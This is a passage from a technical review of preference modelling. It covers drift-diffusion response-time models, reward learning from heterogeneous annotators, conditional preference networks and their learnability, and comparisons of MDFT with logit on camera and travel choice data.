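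Response times can also separate strong preferences from caution. The choice formula is a two-option logit in which the difference in value is 2av, so choices reveal only the product of the threshold a and the drift v. A person with a threshold of 1 and a drift of 2 chooses as consistently as one with a threshold of 2 and a drift of 1, but four times as fast. Response times therefore partly resolve an ambiguity in logit, where a large weight can mean either that someone cares a lot or that they choose consistently.

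Response times don't completely resolve the ambiguity left by choices alone. The model sets the variance of the fluctuations in evidence to 1 by convention, so the drift measures value relative to a person's own noise. If two people care equally but one's evidence is twice as noisy, that person will seem to care half as much.

### How well the estimates work

Drift and threshold can be hard to separate with realistic amounts of data, even if the model is identifiable in theory. In *Parameter identifiability in evidence-accumulation models*, Lüken, Heathcote and colleagues (2025) simulated experiments with known parameters and varied the rate of "errors", which in preference terms are choices of the less valued option. With 150 trials, the correlation between true and estimated drifts was 0.50 when 1 per cent of choices were errors and 0.84 when 25 per cent were.

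When people almost never choose against their preference, tanh(av) is close to 1 and the mean time is close to a ÷ v, so raising the drift and the threshold in proportion barely changes the mean. The ratio of drift to threshold was much easier to recover, with a correlation of 0.94 even at 1 per cent errors. Lüken and colleagues recommend tasks with error rates of 15 to 35 per cent when there are few trials, or 5 to 35 per cent when there are many. In preference learning, this means including some questions the person finds difficult. Hurrying people in some trials also improved the DDM's estimates, but mixing easier and harder trials around the same average error rate did not.

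To find someone's favourite option, the ratio is enough. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use the fact that

average choice ÷ mean decision time = v ÷ a

where a choice of X counts as 1 and a choice of Y as −1. For the person with a threshold of 1 and a drift of 2, this is 0.964 ÷ 0.482 = 2. If the person's caution stays the same across questions, dividing every drift by a doesn't change the order of the options. The learner can then estimate the weights on the attributes by ordinary linear regression.

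Li and colleagues show that a learner gets very little information from easy questions if it sees only the choices. The information in a choice is proportional to its variance, which falls from 0.071 to 0.010 when the drift rises from 2 to 3 with a threshold of 1. A learner could concentrate on difficult questions, but they can't be identified in advance, and people take longer to answer them. Response times make easy questions useful too. For difficult questions, adding response times helped little but didn't make the results worse.

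The researchers tested this on three existing datasets of human choices and response times. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant and simulated answers from it, so the tests assume that people decide as the model describes. The learner had a limited amount of each simulated participant's time to find their favourite option, and it consistently made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. Ignoring the time spent reading and pressing buttons made little difference.

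In two experiments reported in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times* (Clithero, 2018), a drift-diffusion model (DDM) fitted to people's choices and response times predicted new choices better than a logistic model fitted to choices alone. The DDM also predicted how long the new choices would take, which a logistic model can't do. Because the models differed in both their data and their assumptions, the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the better predictions of choices.

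Response times also help distinguish between models like MDFT. *Response-time data provide critical constraints on dynamic models* (Evans, Holmes and Trueblood, 2019) compared MDFT with three other models, including LCA and MLBA, on 12 experiments from six published studies. For some of the datasets, choices alone were inconclusive, and response times were critical for telling the models apart. A learner with only choice data may therefore be unable to tell which model's parameters to trust.

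### Pooling answers from many people

Response times might also help when a dataset mixes people with different preferences, as datasets for training language models usually do. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators slightly prefer response A to response B, with a drift of 0.5, and 30 per cent strongly prefer B, with a drift of −2. If everyone has a threshold of 1, A wins 52 per cent of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model ranks A higher. But the average drift is −0.25, which favours B. The response times give some evidence of the minority's stronger preference, because the annotators who prefer B take about half as long to choose.

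*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and response times together are enough to recover the average drift, even if each anonymous person answers only once. The method converts each answer into an estimate of that person's drift. The choice determines the estimate's sign, and faster answers give estimates of larger magnitude. Each estimate is very noisy, but the errors cancel out on average. The method must also estimate the threshold, which it does mainly from the fastest answers.

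They tested it on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money that day and a larger one later. The target was the average of the preferences they had estimated for each person separately. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the method's estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to this target, where 1 means a perfect match in direction. Bradley–Terry levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Both were therefore close to the target, with the method about 4 degrees away and Bradley–Terry 6 or 7. The gap between them could be much larger in a dataset with stronger disagreements, such as the one in the example.

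The proof assumes that all annotators have the same threshold. If they don't, the method will treat a hasty annotator as one with strong preferences and give their answers extra weight. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and over time. They propose adjustments, but leave a full extension to differing thresholds for future work. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't always adapt to a new type of person from their choices alone, and that adding response times solves the problem, but it also assumes that everyone has the same fixed threshold.

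*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger differences in value for the faster ones. Because only the order within each annotator's list matters, the result would be the same if an annotator took twice as long over every question. A comparison with no recorded time contributes exactly what it would in Bradley–Terry.

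On three kinds of simulated data, this method matched Bradley–Terry with 61 to 83 per cent as many comparisons. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, so it came from the information in them. But those times were simulated too, and in the tests on language models Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between annotators, rather than response times, as the sign of a strong preference. It remains uncertain how much the method would gain from real annotators' times, which also include pauses to reread a long response or check a phone.

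### Slow people and slow choices

A long response time can indicate either more or less consistent choice. Hancock, Hess and colleagues (2023), in *An integrated choice and response time decision field theory model*, linked the number of deliberation steps in MDFT to measured response times in three datasets. People who took longer on average appeared to choose more consistently, but each person's faster choices were typically more consistent than their slower ones.

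The DDM can explain both patterns. With a threshold and drift of 1, doubling the threshold slows a person down and raises their consistency from 88 to 98 per cent. Doubling the drift instead raises consistency by the same amount but makes the person faster. If people differ mainly in caution, and questions differ mainly in how far apart the options are, slower people will be more consistent even though slower choices are less so. A learner that treats every fast answer as a strong preference will therefore make mistakes when it compares people, which supports Kaufmann and colleagues' decision to compare times only within each annotator.

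When the number of steps is fixed in advance, MDFT gets the within-person relationship between time and consistency backwards. It predicts that more steps make choices more consistent, but an individual's slower choices tend to be less consistent. Under the threshold rule, difficult choices take longer because no option gets ahead quickly, as in the DDM, but this version is harder to fit.

Hancock and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between response times and the estimated number of steps. When they fitted logit models to the same choices, the results suggested that MDFT's time parameter has much the same effect as logit's scale parameter, which sets how consistently a person chooses. This fits Szép and colleagues' proof that decay and the number of steps affect choices only through a single scaling factor when there is no inhibition. A high estimated number of steps is therefore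 weak evidence of long deliberation and may just mean that the person's choices were predictable.

### Recording attention

Eye tracking gives some idea of which attribute a person was thinking about, which response times don't show. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, tracked the eyes of 30 people as they compared mobile phone contracts. They recorded each choice, how long it took, and how long the person looked at each attribute.

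Their model gives each contract a value by adding up its values on the separate attributes, and looks for the values that make all three kinds of data probable together. It uses Bradley–Terry for the choices. In one version, response times follow an exponential distribution with

mean time = exp(−c₁ × difference in value − c₂)

where c₂ allows for a person's general speed and c₁ for how much faster they decide when the contracts are further apart. If c₁ is 2, for example, two contracts that differ by half of the value scale take on average 37 per cent as long to compare as two equally good ones. The model treats the time spent looking at an attribute as a sign of its importance. Jiang and colleagues report that combining the three kinds of data brought the models closer to participants' actual preferences, though with 30 people and one type of product, this is early evidence.

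They also assume that once the values are known, a person's choice, response time and attention are independent of each other. This matches the DDM for choices and response times, because choosing X takes as long on average as choosing Y from the same two options. But it conflicts with MDFT for attention. The student's tastes are the same every day, and whether the student picks a salad or a burrito depends on what they happened to think about, a connection that a model assuming independence ignores.

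Rahgooy and colleagues relabel simulated choices only because they have no record of attention. If an eye tracker recorded the order in which the student looked at the attributes before each choice, their network could train on real sequences paired with real choices. The learner could also estimate w directly from how often the student looked at each attribute, and the recording would show which column of M was taste and which was health. But people can look at a calorie count while thinking about how the burrito will taste, so the recorded sequence would still contain errors.

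## Preference reasoning without a model of the mind

MDFT's assumptions about attention and memory are hard to check, and a website that helps customers configure a car may not need them. Researchers in computational preference reasoning represent preferences as formal orderings or scores and make no claim about how a mind produces them. Their main problem is the number of options. A car with 20 yes-or-no attributes comes in 2²⁰ versions, about a million, which is too many for any customer to rank. A useful model has to describe the customer's preferences in a few rules that a program can use to answer questions quickly.

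### Conditional preference networks

People often state conditional preferences, such as "with fish, I'd rather have white wine". A conditional preference network, or CP-net (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011, *CP-nets*), represents a set of these preferences as a graph with one node for each attribute. Arrows lead to an attribute from its "parents", the attributes that affect which of its values the person prefers. A table at each node ranks the attribute's values for every combination of the parents' values. Each rule in a table holds "all else being equal", so it directly compares only options that differ in one attribute.

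Take a diner with three rules:

- fish is better than meat
- with fish, white wine is better than red
- with meat, red wine is better than white

The main course is the parent of the wine. These rules are enough to put all four meals in order:

1. With fish, white is better than red, so fish-white beats fish-red.
2. Fish is better than meat when the wine is the same, so fish-red beats meat-red.
3. With meat, red is better than white, so meat-red beats meat-white.

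The full order is fish-white, fish-red, meat-red, meat-white. Fish with the wrong wine ranks above meat with the right one, which the diner may not have intended. In a CP-net, a bad value for a parent is always worse than a bad value for its child.

Not everyone's preferences fit this pattern. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) describes a diner who prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, and who also prefers red wine with meat and white with fish. The main course and the wine are parents of each other. The diner prefers both matched meals to the two mismatched ones, but no rule ranks meat with red against fish with white. No acyclic CP-net (one whose arrows never form a loop) can represent these preferences.

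Loops can also produce contradictions. If a diner wanted the wine to match the main course but the main course to clash with the wine, they would prefer each of the four meals to the next, in a circle. Acyclic CP-nets never have this problem. Boutilier and colleagues think they are enough for most purposes, partly because a loop implies that all its attributes are equally important, which is rare. A program can remove the loop by merging the main course and the wine into one attribute with four values.

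CP-nets contain no numbers, so they can't represent most trade-offs. In the cafeteria, the student's rules would be that tastier is better and healthier is better. The burrito is tastier than the salad but less healthy, so the CP-net leaves them unranked, as it does every other pair of dishes on the menu. An additive model uses its weights to settle such comparisons, and MDFT uses its attention weights.

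### Soft constraints

A soft constraint gives a score to each combination of values of a few attributes. In one common version, the scores are penalties, and the best option has the lowest total. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) describes soft constraints as a quantitative way to express preferences, unlike the qualitative rules of a CP-net.

If the first diner assigns a penalty of 2 to meat and 1 to a mismatched wine, the totals are 0 for fish-white, 1 for fish-red, 2 for meat-red and 3 for meat-white, which gives the same order as before. If the penalty for meat is only 0.5, meat-red (0.5) moves ahead of fish-red (1). An acyclic CP-net with the main course and wine as separate attributes can't represent this new order, because the diner's preference between fish and meat depends on the wine, and the preference between wines depends on the main course.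 The disadvantage of using penalties is that somebody has to supply the numbers or learn them from choices.

### Which questions are easy to answer

To find the best option in an acyclic CP-net, a program first gives each attribute without parents its best value. It then moves down the graph, choosing the best value for each remaining attribute given its parents' values. For the diner, it picks fish and then white wine. If the kitchen has run out of fish, it picks meat and then red wine. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

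Boutilier and colleagues describe a system for displaying medical records that works this way. A physician sets rules for, for example, how to show an X-ray depending on whether a CT scan is visible. When a reader opens the scan, the program keeps it open and rearranges the rest of the record to suit that choice.

Deciding whether one particular option is better than another can be much harder. To prove that X is better than Y, a program has to change Y into X one attribute at a time, and every change must be an improvement. To get from meat-white to fish-red, it must first switch to red wine and then to fish. If it switches to fish first, it reaches fish-white and gets stuck, because changing the wine to red would make the meal worse. With many attributes there can be many such dead ends, and even the shortest route can be very long.

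The difficulty depends on the shape of the graph. These are the results for attributes with two values each:

| Type of CP-net | Time to decide whether X is better than Y |
|---|---|
| Tree: each attribute has at most one parent | Grows with the square of the number of attributes |
| No loops even if arrows could run both ways | Polynomial, if the number of parents is limited |
| At most one directed route between any two attributes | NP-complete |
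| Loops allowed | PSPACE-complete |

No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. Boutilier and colleagues proved the first three results. Goldsmith and colleagues proved the last by translating planning problems, in which a program looks for a series of actions that reaches a goal, into comparisons between options. They also proved that checking a CP-net with loops for contradictions is just as hard.

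A shop can list its products in a sensible order without answering the hard question of whether the customer's rules favor one product over another. The order only has to be consistent with those rules, and for acyclic CP-nets Boutilier and colleagues give a fast way to find one. With soft constraints, comparing two options only requires adding up their penalties, but finding the option with the lowest total can be NP-hard.

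Sometimes the stated preferences don't settle the matter, as with the salad and the burrito, and the right answer is to say so. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates four language models on problems with 10 to 100 or more items, and distinguishes queries that the given preferences answer from queries that they leave open.

### Learning the rules

In a doctoral thesis, Laing (2020) identifies two obstacles to using CP-nets in practice: comparisons are slow, and the nets are hard to learn from people's behaviour. A learner must work out both the rules and which attributes are parents of which, and most of the attributes in a product catalogue may be irrelevant.

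*Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2010) allows the learner two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the person prefers one option to another. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete conditional preference network (CP-net) and receives a counterexample if the CP-net is wrong. Observing the person's choices can serve the same purpose as equivalence queries, since each choice that contradicts the current CP-net is a counterexample.

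Koriche and Zanuttini prove that counterexamples alone are not enough to learn acyclic CP-nets efficiently. In the worst case, each one rules out only a tiny fraction of the remaining possibilities. If the learner can also ask its own questions, it needs at most

- one more equivalence query than the size of the CP-net (its rules plus its arrows)
- ⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries for each arrow, where n is the number of attributes and the brackets mean rounding up

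Their example is a robot that picks evening clothes for a scientist called Susan. An outfit has six attributes, but only the jacket, trousers and shirt matter to her. She prefers a black jacket and black trousers. She wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers are the same colour and a white one if they are different. The CP-net for these preferences has six rules and two arrows, so the robot needs at most 9 equivalence queries and 6 membership queries. If the outfit had a thousand attributes, the limit on membership queries would rise to 20, and the limit on equivalence queries would still be 9.

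The second limit grows so slowly because the robot finds parents by repeated halving. Suppose it has seen Susan replace a white shirt with a red one, and later a red shirt with a white one. Something else about the two outfits must explain the difference. The robot puts together a hypothetical outfit that combines half the items from the first with the other half from the second, and asks which shirt she would prefer with it. Her answer shows which half to search next. In this case, two questions are enough to identify the trousers.

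Each of these questions compares options that differ in only one attribute. This makes them easy to answer, but Susan never has to give up something on one attribute to gain on another. A learner that had asked the student only questions like these would never find out whether the student preferred the burrito or the salad.

Limiting the number of parents matters a great deal. In *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) calculate the VC dimension of acyclic CP-nets, the largest number of comparisons whose answers could form any pattern. Any learner that uses the two kinds of query needs at least 0.415 times that many queries. With 20 yes-or-no attributes and no limit on parents, the VC dimension is 2²⁰ − 1, so learning could take more than 435,000 queries. With at most two parents per attribute, their lower bound on the VC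 dimension is 75, which shows only that learning takes at least 31 queries.

Alanazi and colleagues also give methods that use only membership queries, which are easier to put to a real person than a complete CP-net. However, the number of questions these methods need no longer grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes, so irrelevant attributes add many more questions.

Koriche and Zanuttini assume that every answer is correct, so a single mistake could send the robot's search into the wrong half of the outfit. Later researchers have relaxed this assumption. Alanazi and colleagues adapted their method for tree-shaped CP-nets to handle a limited number of wrong or missing answers. Allen, Siler and Goldsmith search for a tree-shaped CP-net by making small changes to a candidate, which works with noisy comparisons. *Online learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from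 noisy data* (2017) processes a stream of comparisons and uses a statistical bound to decide when there is enough evidence to change the CP-net. Bayesian methods can also handle noise, but Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive preference elicitation under noisy preference models*, note that processing time limits the use of these methods in real-time conversations with users.

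Most of these methods learn from choices between pairs of options, whereas shoppers usually choose from a long list. *Learning Conditional Preference Networks from Optimal Choices* (Siler, 2017) presents a method that learns from people's choices among all possible combinations or a large share of them. Such choices are closer to the data Rahgooy and colleagues use, though their method needs repeated choices from each menu.

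### CP-nets and MDFT on the same tasks

| | Acyclic CP-net | MDFT |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Always holds | Need not hold |
| Attraction effect | Impossible | Possible if the decoy resembles the target |
| Noise | None in the basic model | Part of the model |
| Usual data for learning | Answers to comparisons | Repeated choices from the same sets |
| Explanation of a choice | Rules the person can read and correct | Scores, attention and competition between options |
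| Finding the best of a million options | One pass through the attributes | No shortcut |

A fixed ordering can't produce an attraction effect. The decoy ranks below A, so the diner never picks it, and adding it doesn't change whether they pick A or B.

Rahgooy and colleagues instead argue that properties such as transitivity, though necessary for optimisation, make computational models less suitable for describing people, who sometimes violate them. This argument is weaker than the one from context effects, because there is little good evidence that people's preferences are really intransitive.

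When MDFT compares two options over enough steps for the normal approximation to hold, the average lead always favours the option with the higher additive value. The majority choices between pairs therefore form a consistent ranking rather than circles. MDFT can still break a stronger rule, under which a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must choose X over Z at least as reliably as they choose X over Y or Y over Z. This can happen because choices between options with sharply different strengths are noisier.

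The advantage of CP-nets is clearest when there are many options. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give about a million options, but if each attribute has at most two parents, an acyclic CP-net needs no more than 75 rules, and a program can find the best option in 20 steps. In MDFT, every option competes with every other, so the feedback matrix S for the same options would have over a trillion entries. MDFT is a theory of how people choose among a few options. A website could use a CP-net to narrow a million cars down to five, and MDFT to predict which of the five the customer will pick.

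CP-nets are also easier to explain and correct. Susan can tell whether the rule about red shirts is wrong by reading it. The scores and attention weights in MDFT have clear meanings too, but the student would struggle to say whether 0.55 is the right amount of attention to taste. Rahgooy and colleagues' network put many of the scores in the wrong order, so an explanation based on them could be wrong even when the prediction was right.

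### Making the rules more flexible

Some of the rigidity of CP-nets comes from leaving out chance. In a probabilistic CP-net, each rule holds with some probability. Suppose that fish is better than meat with probability 0.7, white is better with fish with probability 0.8, and red is better with meat with probability 0.9. On each occasion the diner draws one version of each rule at random and picks the best meal:

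| Meal | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fish-white | 0.7 × 0.8 | 56% |
| Fish-red | 0.7 × 0.2 | 14% |
| Meat-red | 0.3 × 0.9 | 27% |
| Meat-white | 0.3 × 0.1 | 3% |

The same model can describe a restaurant's customers. The 56 per cent is then the chance that a stranger's favourite meal is fish with white wine.

A probabilistic CP-net can account for inconsistent choices and even the similarity effect, but not for the attraction effect. Each draw gives the diner a fixed ranking, and a mixture of fixed rankings obeys regularity, which the attraction effect violates.

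A context-dependent choice function drops this restriction. It assigns a score to an option only in relation to a particular choice set. One simple form is

score of X in a set = u(X) + average of v(X, Y) over the other options Y in the set

where u(X) is the value of X on its own and v(X, Y) is the boost X gets from the presence of Y. Suppose A and B have equal scores until a decoy D arrives with v(A, D) = 1, and all the other boosts are zero. The average boost to A is then 0.5. If hardly anyone picks D, the logit formula raises A's share from 50 to 62 per cent. A neural network could learn u and v from choices without any theory of deliberation.

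Computational models can therefore be flexible, but this flexibility requires more data. Ten options have 90 separate boosts, and a learner that estimates each one individually can't predict the effect of a decoy it has never seen. It could instead learn how the boost depends on the options' attributes, but it would need enough different menus. MDFT derives the influence of each option on the others from the distances between them and a few constants, so a learner can predict the effect of a new decoy from far fewer choices if the distance function is right. The choice function has the advantage when the distance function is wrong, because it can be fitted to a different pattern.

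### Editing each attribute, then comparing

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) model how people simplify information before a choice, but not how their preferences develop over time. Their example is deciding which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. In earlier interviews, some people had described shortcuts such as considering whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, and one interviewee worried that AI systems "don't think like a human".

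Instead of assuming a formula, Cousins and colleagues start from axioms about choices between two options:

- **Complementarity:** The order in which the options appear makes no difference.
- **Weak transitivity:** The probability of choosing X over Z is a continuous function of two others, the probabilities of choosing X over Y and Y over Z.
- **Codomain span:** For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another option that the person would reject in its favour with exactly that probability.
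- **Noninteractive compositionality:** The effect of changing two attributes follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

They prove that the first three axioms imply

P(X over Y) = σ(h(X) − h(Y))

where h gives each option a value and σ is an S-shaped function that turns differences in value into probabilities. The proof shows that there must be a scale on which successive comparisons add up. In logit, this scale is the logarithm of the odds. If X beats Y 73 per cent of the time and Y beats Z 73 per cent of the time, each comparison contributes 1 on this scale, so X beats Z by 2, or 88 per cent of the time.

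The fourth axiom splits h into a sum with one term for each attribute. The person first edits each attribute separately, for example by treating one dependent and two dependents as the same. They then add up the edited values and compare the options. A weaker version of the axiom lets some attributes change how the person edits others. For instance, a patient's years of life gained might count only if that patient has no dependents.

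Cousins and colleagues stress that these axioms are weaker than the classical ones. As they also stress, weak transitivity on its own doesn't assume a single underlying utility, but the first three axioms together imply one, the function h. MDFT doesn't generally satisfy weak transitivity, because its noise in a choice depends on how the two options differ as well as on how good they are.

They tested the model on two existing sets of choices between kidney patients, one from 15 people and one from 40. After cleaning, there were about 383 choices per person in the first study and 330 in the second. The patients differed in attributes such as dependents, life gained, alcohol consumption and time on the waiting list. For each person, the researchers fitted the models to 70 per cent of the choices and predicted the other 30 per cent, then repeated this 20 times with different splits. They also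 simulated five people who used known shortcuts. The mean accuracies were:

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | .90 | .90 | .89 |
| Logistic regression | .90 | .89 | .85 |
| Drift diffusion | .89 | .88 | Not tested |
| Neural network | .89 | .86 | .87 |
| Decision tree | .83 | .79 | .82 |

On the human data, the two-stage model was at most one percentage point more accurate than logistic regression. This is about one choice in the hundred or so held out for each person, and accuracies had standard deviations of 5 or 6 points. The drift diffusion model also used response times but did slightly worse. The two-stage model had a clearer advantage on the simulated people, but the researchers had built them to use the kind of shortcut that the model can represent.

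The main benefit is therefore the explanation. For one participant, the fitted model gave a large bonus for the first dependent and little for the second, nearly ignored past crimes, and counted life gained only for patients without dependents. Logistic regression predicted this person's choices almost as well (76 per cent compared with 78) but missed the threshold and the interaction. Both are plausible, but because the accuracies are so similar, the choices give little reason to believe one account over the other. Asking participants how they had decided would be a better check. Cousins and colleagues say their claims about interpretability still need studies with users.

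Separate editing also can't represent every shortcut. One simulated person gave a point to whichever patient would gain more years of life, however small the difference. Suppose three patients would gain 5, 10 and 15 years. The shortcut puts the 10-year patient one point ahead of the 5-year patient, and the 15-year patient one point ahead of each of the others. But if edited values matched the first lead and the 15-year patient's lead over the 10-year patient, they would put the 15-year patient two points ahead of the 5-year patient. The model can therefore only approximate this shortcut.

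To extend the model to three or more options, Cousins and colleagues add Luce's choice axiom, the stronger form of IIA. They prove that σ must then be the logistic function, so the result is a logit model with edited attributes. Context effects violate this axiom. For example, if a doctor is choosing between two patients, then under the model, adding a third who is slightly worse than the first in every respect can't raise the first patient's chances relative to the second. They also mention an alternative in which each option has its own random error and the option with the highest total is chosen. That is a random utility model, so it can't produce an attraction effect either.

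## Which models predict human choices best

A two-stage model, a logistic regression and a neural network all predicted choices between kidney patients almost equally well. This can mean that the models are equally good or that the test was too easy to separate them. Comparing MDFT with logit also raises a problem of fairness, because MDFT has more parameters and can therefore fit any record of choices more closely, including its random variation.

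### Comparing models of unequal flexibility

The usual measure of fit is the log-likelihood. Each choice adds the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person picked, so totals are negative and values nearer zero are better. Suppose two models both predict that the student will probably have the burrito, but one gives the salad a 31 per cent chance and the other gives it 3 per cent. If the student takes the salad, the first model loses 1.2 points and the second loses 3.5, whereas counting correct predictions would score them the same.

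The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for flexibility:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × log-likelihood

where k is the number of free parameters and n is the number of choices. Lower is better. With 72 choices, an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 2.14 to be worth having.

Researchers can also set aside some of the choices, fit the models to the rest and score them on the ones set aside. This needs no penalty for extra parameters, because a parameter that only fits noise doesn't help predict choices left out of the fit. But those choices usually come from the same kind of choice set as the others, so this tests interpolation. A harder test is to fit the models first and then design new choice sets where their predictions differ most.

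### Choosing a camera

Berkowitsch and colleagues used all three methods. In the first part of Study 1, each of 30 students chose one digital camera from each of 72 sets of three. The cameras differed in five attributes, such as zoom and picture quality. The sets were random, except that the researchers removed any in which one camera dominated another. Each student had a chance of winning a camera they had chosen.

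For the second part, the researchers picked the 72 of 1,000 random sets on which MDFT disagreed most with logit and probit, and 30 students chose from those. The predictions came from parameter values drawn at random from the people in the first part, so they were forecasts for a group.

| | MDFT | Logit | Probit | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free parameters | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean log-likelihood, first part | −48.65 | −50.00 | −50.57 | −79.10 |
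| People for whom BIC was best | 3% | 83% | 13% | – |
| Mean log-likelihood, new sets | −6.81 | −11.99 | −6.50 | −9.79 |

Before the penalty for extra parameters, MDFT fitted 22 of the 30 people best. But it led logit by only 1.35 points on average, and it needed a lead of 4.28 points to offset the penalty for its two.

On the new sets, logit did worse than guessing. It tended to give extreme probabilities, which were sometimes very accurate and sometimes badly wrong. MDFT and probit did about equally well. All three models predicted the same most popular camera in 67 of the 72 sets. MDFT did best on the other five, but that is too few to support a strong conclusion. BIC measures how well a model fits the choices used to estimate it, with a penalty for extra parameters. Logit had the best BIC for most individuals, yet it was the worst at predicting a group's choices from new sets.

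The choice between MDFT and logit hardly mattered in this study if the goal was only to learn what a person values, because the attribute weights from the two models had a correlation of 0.94.

### Choice sets built to produce context effects

Conditions in Study 2 suited MDFT better. In the first session, 48 students filled in missing attribute values to make two products equally attractive. For example, a student might say that a 6.5 kg racing bike at 4,000 Swiss francs was as good as an 8 kg bike at 3,000. A few days later, the students chose from sets containing one of these matched pairs and a decoy, a third product with attributes chosen to favour one of the pair, the target. If the lighter bike was the target, the decoy might weigh 6.6 kg and cost 4,100 francs.

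The last column of the table leaves out choices of the third product, so 50 per cent would mean no context effect.

| Effect | Target | Competitor | Third product | Target's relative share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 61% | 36% | 3% | 63% (60–66) |
| Compromise | 48% | 33% | 19% | 58% (52–63) |
| Similarity | 38% | 33% | 28% | 54% (48–59) |

Each person's relative share pools counts from different sets. Katsimpokis and colleagues later showed that this method can create a false effect. This problem does not affect the attraction result, because so few people chose the decoy that the pooled counts were nearly equal. The similarity result is weak regardless, because rounding had turned half of the similarity sets into attraction sets and the researchers had to discard them.

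Before any penalty for extra parameters, MDFT fitted all 48 people best. Its average log-likelihood was −57.8, against −66.5 for logit and −71.1 for probit. With only two attributes per product, MDFT had three more parameters than logit. For a typical record of 83 choices, the BIC penalty for these was about 6.6 points, less than the 8.7 points MDFT gained over logit. MDFT had the best BIC for 65 per cent of people, logit for 25 per cent and probit for 10 per cent.

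The researchers held out six choices per person, two for each effect, and repeated this with four random draws. MDFT was the best predictor for 68 per cent of people, but its margin was modest. It typically gave a probability of 42 per cent to the option a person picked, compared with 38 for logit, 37 for probit and 33 for guessing. The held-out choice sets were of the same three types as those used for fitting, so the test measured interpolation.

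People who showed a stronger attraction effect tended to show a stronger compromise effect (correlation 0.49) and a weaker similarity effect (−0.53). The compromise and similarity effects were also negatively correlated (−0.58). The fitted MDFT models reproduced the two negative correlations fairly well (−0.53 and −0.45), but predicted almost no correlation between attraction and compromise (0.02). This is awkward for the theory because inhibition produces both of those effects in MDFT, so people with more inhibition should show more of both.

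It is also unclear how much MDFT's success depended on explaining all three effects. The 13 people for whom the evidence most strongly favoured MDFT had a larger compromise effect than the others (68 per cent against 53) but almost the same attraction effect. Berkowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler model that predicts only the attraction effect might have done as well.

The attribute weights now depended heavily on the model. Across attributes, the correlation between the MDFT and logit weights fell to between 0.21 and 0.39, so learners using the two models would often have reached different conclusions about what a student cared about. MDFT's better predictions are some reason to prefer its weights, but they don't show that the weights are right. The matching answers from the first session would be a useful check, since they record the rate at which each student would trade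 one attribute for another.

### Travel choices

By starting from pairs that people found equally attractive, Study 2 made context effects as visible as possible. Travel data give a better idea of how the models do on choices that researchers actually want to forecast. Hancock, Hess and colleagues (2021), in *An accumulation of preference*, fitted logit, MDFT and MLBA to two surveys and to one record of train journeys that people had really made. These are the BIC values for the best version of each model:

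| Data | Choices | Options | Logit | MDFT | MLBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish drivers, survey | 4,214 | 2 | 4,465 | 4,058 | 4,062 |
| UK commuters, survey | 3,680 | 3 | 6,803 | 6,706 | 6,743 |
| UK rail passengers, real journeys | 725 | 2 or 3 | 813 | 806 | 781 |

Both accumulator models beat logit in every comparison. They also beat a random regret model, in which people try to avoid regretting the options they reject. MDFT's lead was largest in the Danish case, but context effects explain little of it. The drivers chose between only two routes, and removing decay and inhibition from MDFT made almost no difference to its fit. Without them, MDFT still had noise that depends on how the two routes differ, as a suitable probit model would. About two-thirds of MDFT's lead in log-likelihood came from the fifth of choices in which the fares differed by less than one krone.

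Competition between options seems to matter more in the commuter survey. MDFT's log-likelihood there was 61 points higher than logit's, and removing its feedback matrix cut that lead by 27 points. But the best estimate of the decay φ2 was −0.57. In the formula for S, a negative value makes preferences grow from one step to the next and similar options strengthen each other, the opposite of what the theory proposes. The model predicted better with parameters that contradict the theory, so its success is poor evidence that people deliberate as the theory describes.

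For the real journeys, MDFT and logit fitted equally well when passengers had two options, and MDFT's lead came from the 118 journeys with three. The researchers also made five random splits of the passengers, each time fitting the models to 80 per cent and predicting the choices of the rest. MDFT predicted better than logit in four of the splits, and MLBA did so in all five. The differences were small. Logit typically assigned a probability of about 61 per cent to the option a passenger took, compared with 62 per cent for the other two models.

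How the researcher describes the attributes can matter more than which model of choice they use. In Hancock and colleagues' 2018 comparison, which used the same commuter survey, logit had a BIC of 7,501 and MDFT had 7,263. By 2021, after changes such as using the logarithm of the fare, logit's BIC had fallen to 6,803. That drop is about seven times the remaining gap between logit and MDFT, and it puts the later logit well ahead of the earlier MDFT.

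The Swiss rail survey in the 2018 paper gave similar results. MDFT's log-likelihood was 72 points higher than a plain logit model's, but only 20 points higher when logit included square-root terms for cost and time. MDFT also took about 200 times as long to run. Comparing with a plain logit model exaggerates what psychological structure adds, because some of the advantage comes from curvature that a utility model could also have.

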